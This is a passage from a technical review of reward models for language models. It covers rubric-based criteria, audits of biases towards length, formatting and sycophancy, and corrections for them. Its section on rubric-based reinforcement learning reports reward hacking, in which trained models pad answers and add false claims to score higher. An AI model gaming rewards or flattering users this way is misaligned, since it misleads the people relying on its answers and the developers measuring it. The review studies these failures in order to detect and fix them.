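| The same model, tuned on the reversal data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Without a criterion, every model scores about 50%, because each pair has one label favouring each response. For the same reason, the longer response and the better-formatted response each win exactly half the time, so neither feature can predict the labels by itself. A model could still learn to reward length when a criterion seems to call for it. The tuned model's training data also included ordinary preference pairs, in which length may well predict the winner. The scores in the table measure how well each model follows a criterion, not how much length or formatting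 affects the rewards it assigns.

The pairs are also easier than real ones. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the two criteria first, then wrote a response to satisfy each, and rejected examples in which the winner wasn't clear. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they accepted easy pairs to avoid ambiguous ones. In a blind check of 100 examples, people chose the intended response 97% of the time. A model could get the pizza example right just by matching "economic impact" in the criterion to "economic perspective" in the response. Real responses to the same prompt usually have similar content and differ in quality.

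The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo also excluded superficial criteria, such as "level of detail", and pairs of criteria that were direct opposites. Annotators who disagree about whether an answer should be thorough or brief are disagreeing about level of detail, and their criteria are direct opposites.

Some of the benefit carried over to other data. On Multifaceted Bench, which contains responses written for different instructions about the user, tuning raised the model's score from 67.9% to 78.7%.

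### Models that ignore the criterion

Pitis and colleagues also tested whether a criterion could override a model's usual preferences. They took pairs from existing datasets and added one of two criteria. The nonsense criterion was an instruction to rate responses at random, so a model that followed it would match the original labels about 50% of the time. The negative criterion was a request for bad examples, with higher ratings for poor responses, so a model that followed it should have matched the labels well below 50% of the time.

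| Model, on Preference Bench | No added criterion | Nonsense criterion | Negative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Mistral reward model | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, tuned on the reversal data | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

Before tuning, the smaller Llama model gave almost the same verdicts when it was supposed to reward bad answers as when it was supposed to reward good ones. Tuning on the reversal data helped a great deal, but not in every test. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the tuned model matched the users' choices 51.8% of the time under the negative criterion. That is close to chance, so tuning had removed the model's usual preference on these pairs but not reversed it.

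These requests are extreme, and a reward model may never have been trained on anything like them. A more ordinary criterion might work better, but the results give developers reason to check that a model responds to a criterion such as "ignore the headings" before relying on it.

### How OpenRubrics derives its criteria

Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write responses to fit known criteria. *OpenRubrics* starts with labelled pairs and works backwards to the criteria:

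1. The team collects pairs with a chosen and a rejected response. Some labels come from earlier datasets and some from automatic checks. For science and medical prompts, two existing reward models rank responses from several language models, and the team pairs the best with the worst.
2. A language model lists the explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit. These become "hard rules".
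3. The model then lists specific reasons why the chosen response is better and rewrites each one as a general "principle" that doesn't mention the topic.
4. A language model judges the pair again under the rubric. The team keeps the rubric for that pair only if the verdict matches the label.
5. The team trains a rubric generator to write such rubrics from the prompt alone, and a judge to pick the winner under them.

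For the walking tours, the specific reason might be that response A avoids the two hundred steps, and the principle might be that a response should allow for its readers' physical limits. The rubric generator never sees the responses it will help to judge, but it learns from rubrics whose author had seen the responses those rubrics were written for. This could help it anticipate differences between responses that someone working from the prompt alone would miss.

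The resulting system, Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1% across ten benchmark measures, compared with 61.7% for the best existing reward model of similar size. The difference is 8.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as an 8.4% gain. The two systems use different base models, so the rubrics may not account for all of the gain. Rubric-RM's base model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 57.7% when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics either, because the training also taught the model to judge. A fairer control would be the same model trained on the same labels without rubrics.

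Rubric-RM's largest improvements were on some tests of instruction following. It led the best existing model of similar size by 13.8 points on the precise-instructions section of RewardBench 2, but trailed the best such model by 3.7 points on FollowBench. On the chat section of RM-Bench, it led by only 1.5 points.

In one example of how hard rules can help, a user asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two reward models without rubrics preferred a longer response that broke the limit, judging it more detailed or vivid. Rubric-RM checked the limit first and chose the shorter response. The limit came directly from the prompt, so it didn't depend on any earlier label.

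### Contrast the responses first

*CDRRM* tries to produce shorter and more relevant rubrics. Most rubrics in existing training data had at least seven items, and many seemed unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a few items at random and retrained the judge, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. They attribute this to redundancy, but the judge may also have been making most of its decisions without the rubric.

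One method adds an analysis step before rubric writing. A large language model assesses each response on the qualities relevant to the prompt, and supports each assessment with a quotation from the prompt and one from the response. It then writes a short rubric that explains the difference between the two assessments. The researchers trained a rubric generator on 3,000 such examples and gave its rubrics to an untuned Qwen3-8B judge.

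This judge scored 86.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 74.7% for a version with no rubric. A version whose rubric generator was trained on rubrics written in a single step scored 75.0%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the analysis.

Unlike the generator in *OpenRubrics*, this one takes both responses as input when it writes a new rubric. In a published example, a user asks for an executive summary of a marketing company's website. One response is a complete paragraph, while the other is long and heavily formatted and breaks off mid-sentence. The generated rubric requires a summary that isn't cut off mid-sentence and has no unrequested headings or bullet points.

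Hardly anyone would think of the first rule before seeing the truncated response. By writing it, the generator has practically chosen the winning response. The improvement therefore reflects both the generator's ability to compare responses and the judge's use of written criteria.

### Criteria from 70 pairs

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that involves no training. A language model writes criteria to explain the label on one pair, then checks whether a judge using them picks the labelled winner. If not, it revises them, up to ten times.

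The method then selects a small, varied set from the accumulated criteria. It turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and looks for the set with the highest coding rate:

coding rate = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε² × n))

Here E contains the vectors, n is the number of criteria and I is the identity matrix. The researchers set ε to 0.5. If every vector has length 1, a single criterion gives a coding rate of ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion, with a vector at right angles to the first, raises it to ½ ln 9, or 1.10. The rate increases with variety but does not measure whether a criterion is right, so "Use headings" could be included because it makes the set more varied.

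The process stopped after 70 preference pairs, when further criteria no longer increased the coding rate. It produced about 60 criteria, which the researchers organised into five groups. With these criteria, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. The Skywork-V2 reward model, which uses the same base model and was trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible, but the judge had already learned a great deal before it was given the criteria. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker judge, improved only from 43.8% to 45.4% with criteria from the same source. General instructions written by people also produced much of the gain, raising Qwen3-8B to 78.9%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, these instructions did slightly better than the learned criteria (83.2% against 82.3%).

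Criteria learned for individual prompts don't always bring a judge up to the level of human agreement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* trained a rubric generator on people's choices between research reports. Its rubrics identified the preferred report 65.7% of the time, whereas experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. A judge could score higher than 71.4%. If each expert's label independently matched a shared standard with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 83% to produce this much agreement, and a judge that followed the standard perfectly would match an individual expert equally often.

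### A bias restated as a principle

The main objection to all these methods is that they infer criteria from existing labels. If the labels favour long or well-formatted responses, that bias may end up in the criteria as a principle.

If an annotator chose the walking tour with the steps because of its headings, *OpenRubrics* would still prompt a language model to list all the reasons that tour is superior. The model's output might include that the tour is easy to scan, generalised to "The response organises information under clear headings". The filter would keep this rubric and discard one about accessible routes. The rubric generator could then learn to reward headings in answers to prompts the annotator never saw.

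The filter should catch careless mistakes better than biases. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on a pair with an obvious winner, a language model would struggle to write a sensible criterion that favours the loser. A bias towards headings is more likely to get through, because headings are easy to describe and check. *OpenRubrics* acknowledges that its rubrics may still reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets. For its science and medical pairs, those biases could include any shortcuts in the two reward models that labelled them.

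Xie and colleagues derived one of their published sets of criteria from HelpSteer3. Its group on clarity recommends concise wording and headings, numbered steps or bullets, but warns against excessive formatting. Removing the clarity group lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 7.1 points, the largest drop for any group, compared with 4.4 points for the group on factual accuracy.

NVIDIA had told the HelpSteer3 annotators to reward useful formatting, so the method may simply have recovered a criterion they were using. That is good for a developer who shares NVIDIA's standard, but not for one who wants a reward model to disregard formatting, and checking agreement with the labels won't reveal this problem. Because the criterion is written down, the developer can find and delete it, unlike a bias hidden in a neural network's weights.

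Another experiment by Pitis and colleagues shows how much more a criterion can raise a reward model's agreement with users when its writer knows the label. GPT-4 wrote two contexts for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, one without knowing the user's choice and one knowing it. The team's tuned reward model agreed with users 77.2% of the time with no context, 78.1% with contexts written without knowing the choice, and 90.9% with contexts written knowing it. Some of the extra 12.8 points could reflect real information about what each user wanted, but GPT-4 could probably write an equally persuasive context for a mistaken choice.

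A fair test therefore has to use new pairs, as the rubric systems above do. Inferred criteria can also help on new pairs. In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo simulated five users with different tastes and labelled pairs for each. It then wrote a profile of each user's preferences from 32 of that user's labels. The tuned reward model predicted the users' choices on new prompts 76.2% of the time with these profiles, compared with 52.8% without them. A profile would presumably also include a user's preference for headings.

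### A judge that can reject the rubric

*C2* offers a partial reply to the objection. Its judge decides whether a rubric is trustworthy before using it.

One experiment used 300 pairs in which the worse response had the more attractive style. For each pair, a language model wrote several rubrics, and GPT-5 rated how well they captured the prompt and the real difference between the responses. A Qwen3-8B judge trained without rubrics scored 61.0% on these pairs. Highly rated rubrics raised this to 74.7%. Poorly rated ones lowered it to 49.3%, about the level of guessing, so a judge that simply follows its rubric can do worse than one without a rubric.

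To create training examples, the researchers compared the base model's confidence with and without each of 16 rubrics for a pair. They measured confidence as a margin:

margin = ln(probability of the labelled winner / probability of the other response)

Suppose the model gives the labelled winner a 40% chance without a rubric, a margin of −0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 70% gives a margin of 0.85 and counts as helpful, because the model now favours the labelled winner. A rubric that lowers the chance to 20% gives a margin of −1.39 and counts as misleading. A rubric that raises it only to 45% counts as neither, because the model still picks the other response.

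The researchers kept the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair of responses. They trained the rubric generator to prefer the helpful one, and trained the judge both to classify rubrics as helpful or misleading and to choose the better response. If the trained judge classifies a new rubric as misleading, it compares the responses again without a rubric.

This made the judge much less sensitive to bad rubrics. When the share of poor rubrics for the same 300 pairs rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge fell from 73% to 52%, while that of the critical judge fell only from 76% to 70%. Both judges had learned from the same preference labels, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between Rubric-RM and its competitors. Rubric-ARM, a related system that *C2* cites, also trains a rubric generator and a judge together. *Generative Reward Modeling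 via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning* (2025) also tries to train reward models with automatically generated criteria.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The full system uses about two and a half times as much text per decision as the ordinary judge. When the researchers gave the ordinary judge the same budget and let it vote repeatedly, it still scored about two points lower than the full system on RewardBench.

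The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. The full system scored 87.8% on RM-Bench. It scored 84.5% without training the rubric generator, 83.3% without the critical judge, and 82.2% without any misleading rubrics in training. Examples of bad criteria apparently helped at least as much as training the generator to write good ones.

However, the labels still determine which rubrics count as helpful. If the label favours the tour with the steps, a rubric that rewards headings will count as helpful and one that requires an accessible route will count as misleading. Critical training would then teach the judge not to rely on the better rubric. The method can protect against irrelevant or confused criteria, but it can't detect a bias that the labels share.

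One published example shows how hard such a bias could be to notice. A user asks how to make bubble solution. The rubric requires multiple detailed recipes with precise measurements, plus optional variations and practical tips. The judge accepts the rubric as helpful and picks the long response. That response is better, because the short one recommends vinegar and leaves out the soap. But the user asked for one method, and the same rubric would penalise a correct two-sentence recipe.

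A rubric can also contain the answer. For a problem about the smallest possible sum of two numbers, the generator wrote an item on whether the response gives 72 or an incorrect value such as 120. A judge can apply that item without doing any mathematics. This is close to the extreme case in the theory, in which the criterion names the preferred response. If the generator had miscalculated, a judge would need to solve the problem itself to notice.

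### Benchmark gains and resistance to style

RM-Bench provides the most direct evidence on spurious features, but its overall score combines the easy, normal and hard pairs. Gains in that score also depend heavily on the starting point. Three of the papers report results for Qwen3-8B judges.

| Method | RM-Bench without a rubric | RM-Bench with a rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CDRRM*, untuned judge | 74.7% | 86.1% | +11.4 |
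| *C2*, trained judge | 81.3% | 87.8% | +6.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, untuned judge | 86.9% | 88.3% | +1.4 |

The final scores are within about two points of each other, while the starting scores differ by 12. The largest reported gain produced a final score slightly below the highest score without a rubric. Differences in prompting, training and the number of votes probably explain much of this, so the size of an improvement is weak evidence of the quality of the criteria. The gain in *C2* also depended on the base model. With Tulu3-8B, another model of the same size, the score rose by only 0.7 points.

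The hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style, are a better test. Xie and colleagues tested the same Qwen3-32B judge on them with and without learned criteria. The criteria raised its accuracy from 77.7% to 82.4%, nearly twice the improvement in its overall score. On hard chat pairs, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 50.9%, which is still only about chance. These criteria came from human labels and included the advice about headings, yet they made the judge less susceptible to style. This counts against the strongest version of the objection, that inferred criteria simply reproduce a style bias.

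The gap between easy and hard pairs also shows how much a reward model depends on style, because only the style of the responses changes between them. The next table compares *CDRRM* with models that don't use rubrics, including two Skywork-V2 models. BR-RM generates written reasoning before its decision, while the Skywork models output only a score.

| Model | Uses a rubric | Easy | Hard | Gap |
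|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama-3.1-8B | No | 89.0% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | No | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| BR-RM, Qwen-8B | No | 91.7% | 76.1% | 15.6 |
| *CDRRM*, Qwen3-8B | Yes | 90.4% | 81.1% | 9.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B with swapped pairs | No | 97.6% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

*CDRRM* has a smaller gap than the other models with 8-billion-parameter Qwen bases. Its larger version, with 14 billion parameters and a tuned judge, scored 83.4% on hard pairs, 13 points above the best earlier rubric system in the paper's headline comparison. The paper reports this as an 18% gain, which is a relative figure. But an ordinary reward model that never receives a criterion has the smallest gap in the table. Reading criteria evidently reduces reliance on style, but better training pairs can also do so.

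Tests on language models trained with these systems assess the systems less directly. Some of these tests adjust win rates statistically for length or style. Xie and colleagues used their rubric-guided judge to label pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model won 54.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and 57.0% after adjustment for style. A version trained with a Skywork reward model won 55.1% before the adjustment and 50.3% after it.

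Rubric-RM's results were mixed. When the same language model was trained on its labels, the adjustment barely changed the Arena-Hard win rate, which went from 52.9% to 53.1%. On AlpacaEval, another set of user requests, adjusting for length lowered the win rate from 47.0% to 41.3%, just below the Skywork version's 41.5%. The model trained on rubric-based labels had evidently won some comparisons by writing longer answers.

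## Audits of trained reward models and rubric-based rewards

Auditors look directly for shortcuts, such as a preference for long answers. They can examine a preference dataset to see which features correlate with winning responses, or a trained reward model to see which features change its scores. They don't need to know the labelling criteria, so they can study datasets whose developers kept no record of them.

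### Patterns in preference data

Many audits start from a list of suspects, such as length or politeness, and miss anything that isn't on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, built a method that finds the features itself, and applied it to seven preference datasets:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and subtracting one vector from the other represents how the two responses in a pair differ. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features.
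2. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the feature only if another language model can recognise it from the description in other pairs.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, after adjusting for the difference in word count.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
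|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises eco-friendly options | −34 |

On LMArena, the comparison website also known as Chatbot Arena, the response with more formatting wins about 59.5% of the time if the formatting effect is symmetrical. This is close to the 60% in the theory section's invented example. The figure is adjusted for word count, so length alone doesn't explain it. But good answers may also be better organised, so the figure doesn't show that users reward formatting for its own sake.

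The criteria in the two rows on refusals conflict. HH-RLHF annotators penalised responses that complied with dangerous requests, while LMArena users penalised refusals. Developers often mix such datasets. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, safety on the RewardBench 2 benchmark improved by 37% with no loss of overall performance.

The method can also be used to check annotators' written reasons. In part of the Community Alignment dataset, annotators explained their choices, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair. When compared with four randomly chosen inactive features, 33.3% of the explanations matched at least one.

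Benchmarks for reward models can contain shortcuts too. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns, such as a minimum number of list items, and write each one as code that returns true or false. They kept a pattern only if its link with the labels in one part of the data also appeared in another part. They measured the link as an odds ratio. For example, a pattern that appeared in 40% of chosen responses and 25% of rejected ones would have an odds ratio of (0.4/0.6) / (0.25/0.75) = 2.

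When the six parts of RewardBench 2 were analysed separately, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected response in Focus. A reward model that penalised long, heavily formatted answers could therefore gain points on Focus without judging their content. Markdown headers helped predict the label in Factuality, as did a teacherly opening sentence in Math. The part on precise instructions was the only one where none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

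The largest odds ratio, 161, was for apologetic refusals in the Safety part. Much of this link is probably legitimate, because a refusal is often the right answer to a dangerous request. But the apology is incidental, and a reward model could learn to reward it.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test a reward model on these patterns, and a pattern in the data doesn't necessarily affect a model. In their main experiments, they edited patterns out of sentence pairs and measured how the predictions of two text classifiers changed. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either classifier. Of the ten patterns they tested, one classifier relied on nine and the other on six.

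### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can test whether a reward model uses a feature by changing only that feature and scoring both versions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with five reward models: three Skywork-V2 models, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

The length test used three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. Padding doesn't change whether an answer is right, so a reward model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with and without padding.

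None of the five models passed. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but usually picked the correct one after padding. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a padded right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses.

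A simple correlation between length and score would not have shown the overcorrection. The Llama-based Skywork model was among those that penalised padding, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 still rose with length (correlation 0.27). Longer responses in that benchmark may often be better, and the correlation can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

The next test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

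To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so a model that ignored suggestions would score 0% in the first column below and 100% in the second.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
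| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

All five reward models were sycophantic, including the Skywork models that resisted attractive formatting on RM-Bench. A reward model can therefore resist one kind of spurious feature but not another.

The audit also found that the order of answer options affected scores, and that each reward model slightly favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. The style correlations averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations.

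Less clearly defined qualities, such as vagueness, are harder to isolate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model rewrite a response to touch on many topics without detail, then make it precise by developing the most relevant topic at about the same length. A vague version of the walking tour might mention history, food, views and easy access, while the precise one would say where the benches are. Matching the lengths keeps word count from deciding the comparison. However, the rewrite also changes how useful the answer is, so a difference in score reflects more than a preference for vague wording.

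### Tracing a bias to a labelling choice

An audit can show that a reward model favours agreement with the user, but it seldom shows which labelling decision caused this. The three Skywork models were trained on the same labels, yet their rates of agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 23.7% to 43.1%, so the base model also affects this rate, as it affected results on RM-Bench.

The way a project generates its responses also affects which preferences its data shows. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM, the dataset of people's scores for AI responses, with Community Alignment. Both projects told people to start conversations about values. PRISM took responses from 21 language models, and these often differed in tone or in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with different values, which mostly differed in content. Annotators can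 only express preferences about things that differ between responses, so the two datasets would show different preferences even if the annotators had identical tastes.

Labelling instructions can still introduce patterns into the data. Ravuru and Srivastava cite work showing that systematic annotation biases strengthen spurious correlations as a dataset grows. They also note that datasets annotated under the same protocol can share its artefacts, which makes it hard to find a clean dataset for comparison.

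Examples in a guideline could unintentionally teach annotators a preference that no criterion mentions. If every sample of a good walking tour has headings, annotators may come to treat headings as part of the standard. An audit of the finished labels would detect this preference but couldn't show whether it came from the examples or from the annotators' own taste. A project could test this by giving all annotators the same criteria, but half of them plain examples and the other half formatted ones, and comparing their labels.

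### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* shows how correcting a bias found in an audit can go wrong. Spurious features tend to correlate with each other, so when a developer stops a reward model from rewarding one of them, training may push the language model towards another.

Its main experiment trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, using scores from a Skywork-V2 reward model minus a penalty for length:

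training score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
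| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the language model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, though, so a developer who checked only that test and response length would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, which indicates that the penalty caused the changes.

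The paper's explanation is that penalising length discourages hedging. With λ at 4, the length penalty for a 20-token caveat is 0.8 points, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for sounding unsure.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't reliably detect this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that four language models trained with the same corrected reward, and therefore the same test results for that reward, can have four different outcomes: a clean success, a success with side effects, a substitution, and an overcorrection that makes the responses worse.

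The reason is that the result depends on what the language model tends to write before training. In the usual mathematical treatment of RLHF, training changes the probability of a response as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original. Suppose β is 1 and the corrected reward model no longer rewards length but still gives confident wording 1 extra point. If a language model sounds confident half the time, training will raise that to e/(e + 1) = 73%. Training with the same reward model will barely change a language model that already sounds confident 99% of the time.

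Published corrections have a related weakness. When the researchers retested one that adjusts scores for length, the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares a language model's answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more. Within prompts, after the adjustment, all four of the newer reward models penalised longer answers on one set of user requests, and for three of them reward correlated more strongly with length than before.

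The paper also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. To provide that evidence, a developer would have to train language models with the corrected reward, or at least use it to select the best of a model's responses, and then measure several features of the responses, including length, confidence and sycophancy.

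### What "ignore length" leaves undecided

That experiment changed the reward and not the annotators' instructions, so applying it to guidelines requires an inference. Suppose annotators are told only to ignore length, and they manage to. They still have to choose a response in every pair. When the two responses are about equally good, an annotator who would have picked the longer one needs another reason, and may pick the one with headings or the more assured tone. The reward model would then learn from those choices.

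Some annotators may go further and choose the shorter response to be safe. Length can strongly affect expert choices, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench showed, so a project has good reason to discourage choosing by length. But labels that favour brevity could also favour sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. However, the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

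A better guideline would say what should decide the comparison. For the walking tours, it could tell annotators to prefer the route that the visitors can finish, and to credit extra detail only if it helps them finish. It could also tell annotators not to penalise a true warning, such as "check that the lift is working". It would also need to let annotators declare a tie. After training, the project should audit how the reward model scores confidence, formatting and agreement, as well as length.

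### Rubrics that reward adding content

More detailed criteria can introduce a shortcut of their own. The clearest evidence comes from projects that use rubrics directly as the reward. A language model writes a response, another model called a verifier checks it against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it satisfies:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features avoided) / total weight

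Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with rubric-based rewards on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics from the automatically generated collection RubricHub. Three leading language models then compared responses from before and after training. In the medical run with the better verifier, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

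The judges also rated the responses on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the balance of the rubrics was responsible. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of something undesirable. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

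A rubric for the walking tour illustrates the possible effect of this imbalance. The short tour is accurate but covers less, while the long one covers everything but directs visitors to a toilet that closed last year.

| Criterion | Weight | Short tour | Long tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says where visitors can sit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the distance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Says where to find toilets | 2 | 0 | 2 |
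| Describes public transport | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contains no false statements | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 9 |

The long tour scores 0.9 and the short one 0.6. Mentioning the closed toilet earns 2 points and loses 1, so the false statement raises the score. Once the tour has failed the last criterion, further false statements lose no more points, while every extra sentence is another chance to satisfy a criterion about content. A project that used these totals to label the pair would prefer the longer response, and an ordinary reward model trained on such labels could learn to reward length.

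The training results fit this account. The share of presence criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Weighted by group, these changes amount to a gain of about 13.4 points and a loss of about 0.2. Responses grew much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Longer responses also tended to satisfy more presence criteria, but not more of the others.

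This evidence is correlational because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary the balance of the rubrics. It also concerns rubrics used as rewards, where a language model has thousands of attempts at finding a weakness in the rubric. Annotators who read a rubric before comparing two finished responses can still notice padding, but a fixed formula that adds up their answers can't detect it.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) found nearly the same pattern with rubrics from RubricHub. Training on the usual reward raised satisfaction of presence criteria by 15.0 points but lowered satisfaction of absence criteria by 3.2 points. A reward that also accounted for whether each part of a response was necessary produced almost the same gain on presence criteria and a 5.7-point gain on absence criteria.

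In the walking tour example, raising the weight of the last criterion from 1 to 5 would reverse the result, giving the short tour 10/14 = 0.71 and the long one 9/14 = 0.64. In practice, changing weights may not be enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a model trained with reweighted rubrics scored 25.3 for the appropriateness of its answers, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model.

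A length-matched version gave responses that were 42% shorter but no more appropriate, and the paper concludes that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". Training a model to imitate the responses published with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the damage seems to come from adding up points for separate items. The paper's own method combines related criteria into larger protocols. Under equal length limits, its answers won 83% of decided comparisons with those from ordinary rubric training in medicine and 79% in science.

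The wording of individual criteria matters too. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked by the verifier as satisfied by a response that all three judges rejected. With a weak verifier on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

In 36% of the errors, the criterion had several requirements and the verifier accepted a response that met only some of them. "Gives the distance and the number of benches" would be better as two criteria. However, splitting it adds another item that rewards content, so the rubric's author should also check the overall balance.

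### Corrections made after or during training

Developers can also try to remove shortcuts without changing the labels. Fein and colleagues do this after training. They take answers with and without a feature, such as padding, and calculate the average difference between the reward model's internal representations of them. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the representation h of every new response:

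corrected h = h − (p · h) p

For the DeBERTa model, the method cut the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed on sycophancy because the direction representing agreement with wrong suggestions also carried useful information about correct ones.

Other corrections change the training itself. The method in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) requires a list of shortcuts and a way to measure each one. A program counts characters and measures variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. The training objective penalises any correlation between these measurements and the reward. It also requires a slightly larger score gap when the two responses in a pair have similar measurements, since such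 pairs are more likely to differ in substance.

The resulting reward model had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, and its average of 71.0% was the highest in the paper's comparison. But it scored 46.9% on the hard pairs, below chance and behind another model's 53.0%, so style evidently still misled it despite the near-zero correlations. The paper also measured correlation with GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, which most developers would want a reward model to track.

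Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, require rules for editing a response's surface without changing its meaning. During training, their method strips features such as formatting or wordiness from the chosen response and checks how far the gap in score changes. Pairs with large changes then count for less:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If removing the headings from the winning tour cuts its lead from 1.0 to 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the pair's weight falls to 0.4. If the edit reverses the ranking, the sensitivity rises further.

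The method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Calculating the sensitivities only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's score to 38.5%.

The smaller model's starting score on the hard pairs was worse than chance, even though its training labels came from HelpSteer3, which had a written guideline. The guideline didn't prevent reliance on style, but it may have helped, since nobody trained the same model on labels made without it. Some of what *DynaCF* treats as a shortcut was also part of NVIDIA's standard, which rewards useful formatting.

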